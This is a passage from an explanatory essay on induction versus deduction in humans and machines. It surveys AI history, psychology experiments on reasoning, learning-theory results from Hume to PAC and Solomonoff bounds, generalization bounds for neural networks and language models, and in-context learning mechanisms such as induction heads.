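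Cardon and colleagues tried to date the wider change by counting citations. They found that neural networks led in the early years of cybernetics, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s. Their count is a rough guide to induction and deduction, because they searched for terms such as "expert system" and "perceptron" but left out decision trees and support-vector machines, which also learn from data. Many researchers preferred support-vector machines to neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s.

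On this evidence, learning machines were prominent until about 1960, programs with hand-written rules led from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, and induction took over between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. In 1997, Pat Langley complained in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that machine learning had concentrated on supervised induction for simple tasks and lost touch with AI's original aim of building complete intelligent agents. The neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the present boom came about twenty years after the shift to induction, and it replaced other inductive methods.

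Some of the disagreement over dates comes from differences in what people call AI. After expert systems disappointed their investors, many researchers avoided calling their work AI. Langley later recalled that by 2000 many people in machine learning treated it as a field separate from AI. A history of what people called AI will therefore have a longer deductive period than a history of programs that did something intelligent. Michèle Sebag, who counts machine learning as part of AI from the start, describes a shift from logical to statistical induction rather than from deduction to induction.

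### Two meanings of "cause and effect"

The complaint that AI rests on fixed rules of cause and effect confuses a program's rules with causal laws. In an expert system, a rule's condition triggers an action by the program, but the condition needn't be a cause in the world. In the fever rule, the program infers the infection from the fever, even though the infection causes the fever.

A causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the term, represents what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose air pressure falls on 20 days out of 100. On those days a barometer reads low, and storms follow on 15 of them. On the other 80 days it reads high, and storms follow on 4. The probability of a storm given a low reading is 15/20, or 75%. Pearl calls this an association, and a program can learn it from records alone.

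Now suppose someone forces the needle to "low" every day. This doesn't change the weather, so storms still come on 19 days out of 100. In Pearl's notation,

P(storm | low) = 0.75, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.19.

The second calculation requires knowing that pressure moves both the needle and the weather, and that the needle doesn't move the weather. We can't learn this from the table of readings and storms alone, because the table would look the same if barometers caused storms. Pearl distinguishes a further kind of question, about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the pressure had stayed high.

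Pearl helped bring probability into AI in the 1980s with Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain beliefs and update them as evidence arrives. Communications of the ACM quotes his later complaint that machine learning is "just fitting a curve to data". He thinks machine learning has too little cause and effect, while the historical argument is that AI has had too much. Both can be right, because the older programs had plenty of condition-action rules but mostly lacked causal models. Pearl's point also applies to induction by people, who can't learn what causes storms from a table of barometer readings alone either, though they can move the needle or ask someone who understands barometers.

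### Cards and syllogisms

If people naturally reason by deduction, they should find this puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason easy. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Insight into a Reasoning Task* (1970), Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the results of 128 people. Only 5 chose correctly. The most common choice, made by 59 people, was the equivalent of E and 4, and 42 chose only the equivalent of E.

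People do much better with some familiar rules. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". The cards showed what four people were drinking or how old they were. Of 40 students, 29 correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, and none solved an abstract version. But these students had to catch people breaking a rule, whereas Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true. The improvement may come from that difference as much as from familiarity.

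Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) argued that the usual answer to Wason's puzzle is sensible if people treat it as induction. Suppose you suspect that a rare mushroom makes people ill. You would learn more by asking ill people what they ate than by asking healthy people, because almost none of the healthy people will have eaten the mushroom. Asking the ill corresponds to turning over the 4. Their argument supports the view that people bring inductive habits even to a deductive puzzle. But it doesn't make the answer right, because the puzzle concerns only four cards and even numbers aren't rare.

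Syllogisms give a more mixed picture. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed necessarily from their premises. They varied separately whether the argument was valid and whether the conclusion was believable. One valid argument went: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive. Swapping the terms in the conclusion gives "some addictive things are not cigarettes", which is believable but doesn't follow. Across three experiments, people accepted these shares of the conclusions:

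| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. People responded to the logic, but their existing beliefs about cigarettes affected them more, even though they were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed.

### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum's number game tests induction. A computer program accepts some whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden concept. The player sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges how likely the program is to accept others. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000), Tenenbaum reported the average judgements of eight people. After seeing only the number 16, they gave middling ratings to many numbers, including other powers of two and numbers close to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and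 64, they accepted the remaining powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favoured nearby numbers.

Four examples were enough to change the whole pattern of judgements, and Tenenbaum explained this with Bayes' rule. Let h be a possible concept, |h| the number of numbers it covers, and n the number of examples. If all the examples belong to h, then

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ,

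and otherwise the probability is zero. P(h) is the prior, which says how plausible the concept was before any examples. The second factor favours small concepts, because a large one would make this particular set of examples a bigger coincidence. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and 6 powers of two from 2 to 64. A single 16 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, about 4,800. To rate a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that include it, so its ratings are spread widely after one example and become sharp after four.

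The concept "powers of two except 32" covers only 5 numbers, so after four examples its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". People still don't choose it, and the model can match this only if the concept has a much lower prior. The prior therefore acts as the inductive bias.

Only eight people took part, though others have since used the game with more. The players had learned about powers of two at school, and Tenenbaum gave his model a list of possible concepts. The result therefore shows how people choose among abstractions they already have, but not how they acquired them.

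Tenenbaum, Charles Kemp, Thomas Griffiths and Noah Goodman took up that question in *How to Grow a Mind*, published in *Science* in 2011. They argued that people learn so much from so little because abstract knowledge guides their inductions, and that people acquire this knowledge by induction too, at a higher level. An example from Nelson Goodman, who also supplied Putnam's Ukuk puzzle, shows how this could work. You draw marbles from several bags, and one gives only red marbles, another only blue, another only green. You then draw a single yellow marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be yellow. One marble is poor evidence about a bag, but you have learned from the earlier bags that each contains a single colour. In the group's models, the program learns about particular bags and about bags in general at the same time, and it can learn the general lesson first because every bag contributes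 evidence to it.

They also argued that such knowledge has a structure, like a tree of animal species or a network of causes, and that the mind uses statistics to choose among structures. *The New Associationism* (2026) similarly contrasts learning as adjusting parameters, which now dominates AI, with learning as constructing theories. On the 2011 account, people construct theories but judge them statistically, so being statistical would not by itself prevent a machine from forming abstractions. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied in 2013 that modellers of this kind had often picked tasks that suited their models and chosen priors after seeing how people behaved. A model with adjustable priors can fit many different results, so the good fit in the number game is weaker evidence than it looks.

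### People also deduce, and their inductions go wrong

People have little trouble with the simplest deductions. Nearly everyone who is told that if there is a P then there is a Q, and that there is a P, concludes that there is a Q. People do worse at reasoning from the absence of Q to the absence of P, which they need to do to choose the 7 in Wason's puzzle.

Lance Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, found that people can also switch between deduction and induction. He gave them valid but absurd arguments, such as "If Jill rolls in the mud, she gets clean; Jill rolls in the mud; so Jill gets clean", and invalid but plausible ones, such as "Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill gets dirty". People asked to judge validity favoured the first kind, and people asked how strongly the premises supported the conclusion favoured the second. If people judged arguments on only one scale, changing the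 instructions shouldn't have reversed the order.

These experiments don't measure how much of everyday thinking is inductive, so they can't show that people think "mainly" by induction. They do make it likely that induction comes more easily than deduction, since belief and past experience keep interfering when people try to deduce.

But people also make systematic errors in induction, so a machine meant to match them should not be held to perfection. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, people test a guess mostly with cases they expect to fit it. They also neglect sample size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1972) described a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The small hospital would, with about 55 such days against about 25, because small samples vary more. Of 95 students,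 53 said the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals.

Daniel Osherson and colleagues described an odder mistake in *Category-Based Induction* (1990). When people are told that robins have some unfamiliar property, they tend to think it more likely that all birds have it than that ostriches do. A single step of deduction would correct this, because if all birds have the property, ostriches have it. People seem to judge instead by how typical robins are of birds and how little they resemble ostriches.

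## What learning theory proves about any learner

A more careful reasoner could avoid the mistakes about hospitals and ostriches, but other limits on induction apply to every learner, human or machine. People sometimes cite these limits against machine learning, but like Hume's problem, they can't explain why machines would fall short of people. Learning theory also provides guarantees, some of which cover large neural networks.

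### Hume's circle and Goodman's emeralds

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Suppose bread has nourished you every day so far and you expect it to do so tomorrow. Deduction can't justify this expectation, because tomorrow's bread could make you ill without any contradiction. The fact that such expectations have usually turned out right can't justify it either, because arguing from past cases to future ones relies on the same kind of inference that needs justifying.

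Hume's question still arises if we claim only that inductive conclusions are probable, as the essay in Glass Bead explains. If "probable" means "frequent so far", we need a reason to think the frequency will continue. If it means anything else, we need a reason to expect probable things to happen rather than improbable ones.

Nelson Goodman, the source of Putnam's puzzle about Ukuk, found a difficulty that remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody digs up until 2101.

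Whether "grue" seems artificial for mentioning a date depends on which words we start with. Goodman showed this by adding the word "bleen", which is "grue" with the colours swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so to them our word would be the one with a date in it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, treat this as a problem of describing induction, separate from Hume's problem of justifying it. Even if we knew that extending past patterns is justified, we still wouldn't know which pattern to extend. The four pairs of numbers raised the same difficulty, since they fit both squaring and the rule that gives 49 for 5.

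People agree about emeralds only because they share a bias towards "green".

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems quantify this difficulty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with an example about bowls of oatmeal, slightly altered here. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. A learner has tried five kinds and knows which of them are tasty. Each of the other three could be tasty or not, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities, and the five known results don't rule out any of them.

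Whatever the learner predicts for those three kinds, its predictions are right about

- all three in 1 of the 8 ways,
- two in 3 of the ways,
- one in 3 of the ways,
- none in 1 of the ways.

On average, a learner gets (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5 out of 3 predictions right, or 50%. This is true whether it predicts according to the simplest pattern it finds or predicts the opposite.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of the result that a learner can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this by drawing each learner's performance across all possible problems as a curve, with the same area under every curve.

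The count doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at its predictions. A person who fills in the three blanks has also chosen one of the eight combinations, so the same average applies. Wolpert draws this conclusion about scientists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He treats two scientists who choose among learning algorithms in different ways as learning algorithms themselves, so without assumptions about the world, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are more cautious, because the theorems concern rules that fix a conclusion for every possible set of data, and human reasoning may not follow such a rule. That is a fair point about the formal statement, but the average over the eight combinations still applies to a person who fills in the blanks without following a rule.

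The more serious weakness is that the average gives all eight outcomes equal weight. If they were equally likely, the five bowls already tried would carry no information about the rest, and nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which objects that the theorem assumes a universe where learning is impossible and then shows that all learners are equally bad at it. Wolpert replied that anyone who claims the universe is more favorable to learning has to prove it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert also has to justify his own assumption and has not done so.

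A weaker statement holds without any averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the oatmeal example, all three predictions may be wrong, and a learner with the opposite habit would then score 100%. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, and every bias fails in some situation.

### A language and a sequence that defeat the learner

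In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can find out about a language from correct sentences alone. In a simple example, the language L₁ contains only the sentence *a*, L₂ contains *a* and *aa*, L₃ contains *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, and so on. Another language, L∞, contains every string of *a*'s. A teacher secretly picks one of these languages and recites its sentences forever, in any order and with any repeats, as long as each sentence appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner names a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

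Suppose a learner can identify each of the finite languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The teacher repeats *a* until the learner names L₁, which must happen eventually, because L₁ may be the right answer. The teacher then recites *a* and *aa* until the learner names L₂, adds *aaa* until it names L₃, and continues in the same way. Over infinite time the teacher recites every sentence of L∞, but the learner never stops changing its answer. So a learner that can identify all the finite languages can't identify L∞. Guessing L∞ early doesn't help, because if the language is L₅, no correct sentence will reveal the mistake.

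Corrections would solve the problem. The learner could name L∞ until the teacher told it that some string was not a sentence, and then name the language whose longest sentence was the longest it had heard.

Gold's theorem also applies to children, because its proof assumes nothing about how the learner works. Yet children learn to speak, mostly from correct sentences. One possible explanation is that they never consider some logically possible languages, and the ones they do consider don't form a family like this. They may also get other evidence, such as blank looks from their parents. Or they may not identify the language exactly, but come close enough to talk to people. All of these explanations could apply to a machine too.

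Putnam's 1963 proof about prediction was aimed at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version. For any computer program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to each possible next digit, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we run the program and add the digit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

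For example, suppose that after n digits, k of them 1s, the program gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, a classic rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Before any digits the probability is 1/2, so we choose 0. It then falls to 1/3, so we choose 1. That brings it back to 2/4, so we choose 0, and then it is 2/5, so we choose 1. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a probability above 50%, even though the pattern is easy to see.

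A program that can recognise alternation will fail on some more complicated sequence. Because we build that sequence by a fixed procedure, a second program can follow it and predict every digit correctly. So no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce.

If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's predictions, then that person would also fail to learn some computable pattern. If it couldn't, Putnam's proof doesn't apply directly, but an opponent who heard each guess before choosing the next digit could still make every guess wrong. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives further limits on computable inductive logics.

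### How many examples are enough

A learner that can't succeed on every possible rule may still succeed on a restricted set of rules, and theorists can calculate how many examples it needs. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner must find a rule, not necessarily the exact one, whose error rate on new cases is at most ε. It is allowed to fail with probability at most δ, because the examples it receives might happen to be unrepresentative.

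Let H be the learner's hypothesis class and |H| the number of rules in it. The learner sees m examples, drawn independently and at random from the same source as the future cases, and picks any rule in H that fits them all. To find how large m must be, we call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε.

1. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
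2. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Setting this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose each case has 10 inputs that can be 0 or 1, and that ε and δ are both 0.05. One small class contains only conjunctions, such as "input 2 is 1 and input 7 is 0". A conjunction can require each input to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. The formula gives about 280 examples.

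Now suppose the learner can choose any rule. The 10 inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a rule can label each one in two ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. The formula then gives about 14,300 examples, far more than the number of combinations. This bound is loose, because if all combinations were equally likely, a little over 3,000 random draws would already include about 95% of them. But a learner that has to see nearly every combination before it can predict well is only memorising.

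But a learner doesn't have to exclude most rules in advance. The calculation above gives every rule an equal share of the permitted risk δ. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) describes a version with unequal shares. We give each rule h a prior P(h), as in the number game, with the priors adding up to at most 1. In the formula, ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H|.

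Suppose we divide half of the prior equally among the conjunctions and the other half equally among all possible rules. If a conjunction fits the data, the learner needs about 294 examples, only 14 more than before. If only some patternless rule fits, it still needs about 14,300. So the learner can consider every rule without needing many more examples, as long as its prior favours the right ones.

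For many learners, the rules cannot be counted, because a rule with adjustable numbers has infinitely many versions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead measured how flexible a class of rules is. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number d for which its rules can label some set of d points in every possible way. Straight lines can divide the three corners of a triangle in all 8 ways, but they cannot divide any set of four points in all 16, so the class of straight-line divisions of a plane has VC dimension 3. The perceptron proof described earlier showed this limit for one set of four points, since no line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d, and if d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee that holds for every source of data.

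### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who had earlier designed the induction machine, proposed a way to consider every computable pattern at once. His method takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that could be producing the data. In a simplified version, a program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

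Write wᵢ for the weight of program i and μᵢ(x) for the probability it gives to a sequence x. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

We can measure a predictor's loss in bits. If it gave the digit that actually came next a probability p, it loses −log₂ p. That is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and nothing for a certain one. The total loss over a sequence is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x). It follows that

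loss of the mixture − loss of program i ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the mixture loses at most about 100 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Guessing each digit with 50% probability would lose a million bits over a million binary digits.

Putnam proved that for every predictor a computer can run, some computable sequence defeats it. This is consistent with the bound because no computer can run Solomonoff's method. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the method did badly forever, which the bound rules out. Computers can run approximations of the method, but Sterkenburg points out that none of them keeps the universal guarantee.

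He also doubts that the method justifies a preference for simplicity. The proof of the bound requires only that the weights be positive, so they need not depend on program length. Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" built in, the grue hypothesis about emeralds would be the shorter one. Changing the language changes the bound only by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so for any particular sequence two versions of Solomonoff's method may give completely different predictions.

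### Why networks that can memorise also generalise

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues published "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization", which described an experiment that seemed to put neural networks outside this theory. They trained image classifiers on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned the labels. When trained on the correct labels, the same kind of network did well on photographs it had never seen. A class that can fit any labels on the training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so VC theory gives no useful guarantee for it.

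Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that how well a learner generalises depends on which rules it prefers, whereas VC dimension measures only which rules it could represent. He illustrates this with a polynomial that has many more terms than the data require, trained with a loss that penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. The penalty is the sum of γʲ × wⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number above 1.

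For the four pairs of numbers, with γ = 2, squaring has a single coefficient of 1 and a penalty of 4. The rule that gives 49 for 5 multiplies out to n⁴ − 10n³ + 36n² − 50n + 24, and its penalty is 11,576. A learner that can represent both will therefore strongly prefer squaring. Among all polynomials up to n⁴ that fit the pairs, the one with the lowest penalty gives about 24.7 for 5, so the preference leads close to squaring but not exactly to it. If the data were random noise, the same learner would use the higher powers of n to fit them. Wilson shows that such a polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly and also describe structured data reasonably well, a combination that had seemed strange in neural networks.

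A version of the PAC bound makes this precise for learners that may make some training errors. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

To apply the bound to a network, we can compress the trained network into a file and choose a prior that roughly halves with each extra bit in the file. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. If a network trained on it compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the square root is about 0.24, so with δ = 0.05 the error on new photographs is at most 24 percentage points above the training error.

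The bound is worthless for random labels, as it should be, because they contain nothing to learn. Writing down 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them can hardly be compressed to much less, so the square root exceeds 1. Unlike VC dimension, this bound can therefore distinguish the two halves of Zhang's experiment. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues proved a bound of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters, at 95% confidence.

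PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, refine the idea. Many slightly different settings of a network's weights usually work about equally well, so we can specify the weights roughly, using fewer bits. The number of bits then depends on how far the spread of acceptable settings has moved from the prior. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to get a useful bound for a small network that recognised handwritten digits, but not when the labels were random.

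These bounds show that a network will generalise if training finds a compressible rule, but they don't explain why training finds one. Part of the reason seems to be that most settings of the weights produce simple rules. Mingard and colleagues gave networks random weights and recorded which rule each one computed. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard file-compression method. Wilson cites a more direct test from 2022, in which Chiang and colleagues tried random weights until some fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones. Random search is only practical for small problems, but its success there suggests that the preference for simple rules doesn't come mainly from the training procedure. Training can still affect when a network finds such a rule, and some networks learn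 a general algorithm only long after they have memorised their examples.

Making a network larger can strengthen its preference for simple descriptions of the data. As researchers add parameters, the error on new cases sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks at about the size where the network can only just fit its training data. Wilson explains that in larger networks many more settings fit the data, and settings that give a simple description of it make up a growing share of those that fit. He says it is an open question why larger models compress better, though there are some good clues.

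### Bounds for language models

Useful bounds are harder to prove for language models because of their size. Most attempts have produced bounds that theorists call vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing better than guessing. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for some large models in 2024, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the 2024 bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 holds for a copy with each weight compressed to 2 bits, and may not hold for the original model.

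*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss was 7.37. The bound guarantees that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of at least 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for uniform guessing and about 1 in 165 for the measured loss. With a smaller sample, the bound was vacuous. Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, had a better bound of 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds guarantee better performance than guessing, but they account for only a small part of what the models can do.

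Others have applied the theory to learning after the main training. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers a developer who leaves the weights unchanged and searches for the prompt that works best on some examples. The number of possible prompts is still enormous. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the prompt has 20, ln|H| is about 216, and the PAC formula above requires some 4,400 examples. The paper therefore uses more informative priors, which favour some prompts from the start. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the theory to the kind of training that produces reasoning models.

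### Is the world simple enough?

A preference for simple rules helps only if the true rules are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they usually are, and that this is why the no-free-lunch theorem has so little effect in practice. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Fewer than one in a million sequences of a given length have a program at least 21 bits shorter than the sequence itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore taken almost entirely over datasets with no pattern.

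Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, and the labels shrank far too much to have been random. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, and compression bounds accounted for most of their performance. So a bias that engineers built in for images was also useful for data with no spatial layout. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probability than complicated ones, and that untrained language models with random weights were similarly biased towards simple sequences.

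This is good evidence that one learner can handle many kinds of real problems. It doesn't answer Hume, because the compressibility of past datasets is just another observation about the past. Sterkenburg adds that compressibility always depends on the choice of compression method. He thinks asking which data suit a network's particular bias is more useful than treating that bias as an approximation to Solomonoff's.

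Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can have good reasons for using a learning method without first settling whether nature is simple or uniform. Wolpert had concluded that standard methods have no more formal justification than their opposites. The problem with this conclusion shows up when a learner that picks the rule in H with the fewest training errors is compared with a contrary learner that picks the rule with the most. Whatever the source of the data, the first learner's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most √(ln|H| / 2n), which is about 7 percentage points for the 59,049 conjunctions and 1,000 examples. By the same mathematics, the contrary learner's expected error is within about 7 points of the worst rule's. Anyone who has reason to think that H contains a good rule therefore has reason to prefer the first learner.

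The reason for trusting H has to come from somewhere else. A chemist may know which properties of a molecule are likely to matter, but they learned this through earlier inductions, which had their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that following these assumptions back leads to Hume's original problem, which machine learning neither solves nor makes worse. They also say that deep learning fits their account less neatly, because a network's training method is hard to separate from its assumptions about the data.

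Their guarantee, like the PAC, VC and compression bounds, requires the training examples and test cases to be drawn independently from the same source. (Solomonoff's bound doesn't, but no computer can run his method.) Suppose that in the source of our 10-input examples, inputs 3 and 7 always agree, as colour and ripeness might in fruit from one orchard. The rules "input 3 is 1" and "input 7 is 1" will fit equally well, and no number of examples from that source can show which is correct. The PAC guarantee holds whichever rule the learner picks, because the two rules give the same answer on every case from that source. If the learner is then given fruit from another orchard, where colour doesn't always match ripeness, and it has picked the wrong rule, it will misjudge every fruit in which the two don't match.

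Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, because it fits the examples through an incidental feature and fails when that feature changes. A person who had seen fruit from only one orchard could make the same mistake. But people value abstractions because they carry over to cases unlike the ones they came from. Critics who say machines can't form abstractions mostly have such cases in mind, and these guarantees don't cover them.

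## How a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt

When a language model is given the four pairs of numbers in its prompt and answers 25 for an input of 5, the mechanism that produced the answer was already in its weights. Researchers have found parts of this mechanism by training small models on controlled tasks and by altering the internals of larger ones to see what goes wrong.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that hold a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of the text and update these vectors layer by layer. Each layer usually has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens. A head computes a query qᵢ for the token at position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for the token at every position j up to and including i. The better qᵢ matches kⱼ, the more of vⱼ the head adds to the vector at position i. Queries and keys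 therefore determine which tokens a head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes.

### Copying what came next

The simplest known mechanism is the induction head, which continues A B … A with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for such heads in 34 transformers. One of their test passages was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the word "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the text reaches "The Durs" for a second time, the model completes it as follows:

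1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for the first "leys" now records that "urs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the newest token, the second "urs". The query matches keys that record a preceding "urs", so the head attends to the first "leys".
3. The head copies "leys" into the vector at the newest position, which makes "leys" more probable as the next token.

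This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the head isn't using a stored table of word pairs.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the correct 500th token typically got less than 1.2 times the probability of the correct 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the ratio rose to about 1.5, and induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models never improved in this way, because the mechanism needs two layers. But when the researchers changed the design so that one layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

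*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the removal test to somewhat larger models, which had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably also relied on something else. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer, the training time needed for induction heads to form grows with the square of the prompt's length.

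An induction head infers an unobserved case from observed ones, which counts as induction under the definition given earlier. It also makes the kind of mistake that induction makes. In the Harry Potter passage, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models predicted "Potter" less well once they had induction heads. But philosophers usually mean more by induction than expecting the same thing to follow again. An induction head forms no general rule and doesn't compare rival regularities, because training has already fixed which regularity it extends. If a prompt gives the squares of 1 to 4 and ends with "5 →", an induction head has no earlier 5 whose continuation it can copy.

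Some induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped to label pairs of words. The label was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At "April frog:", the head should therefore attend to lines like "March snake: 0". On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on lines of the correct type. The head depends on categories the model already had, such as "month" and "animal", and it still finds a similar case and copies the label. For the squares, the most similar input to 5 is 4, so this method would give 16 instead of 25.

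### Fitting a function inside the prompt

To answer 25, a model has to compute a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested whether a transformer can learn to do this for simple functions. Each of their functions multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and added up the results. With two inputs instead of 20, a prompt might be:

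(1, 0) → 3
(1, 1) → 5
(2, 1) → ?

The first example shows that the first coefficient is 3. The second example shows that the second coefficient is 2, so the answer is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, on prompts of this kind, without any ordinary text. Every prompt used new random coefficients and inputs, and training reduced the squared error of the model's predictions. They then froze the weights and tested the transformer on new functions, whose coefficients it could infer only from the prompt.

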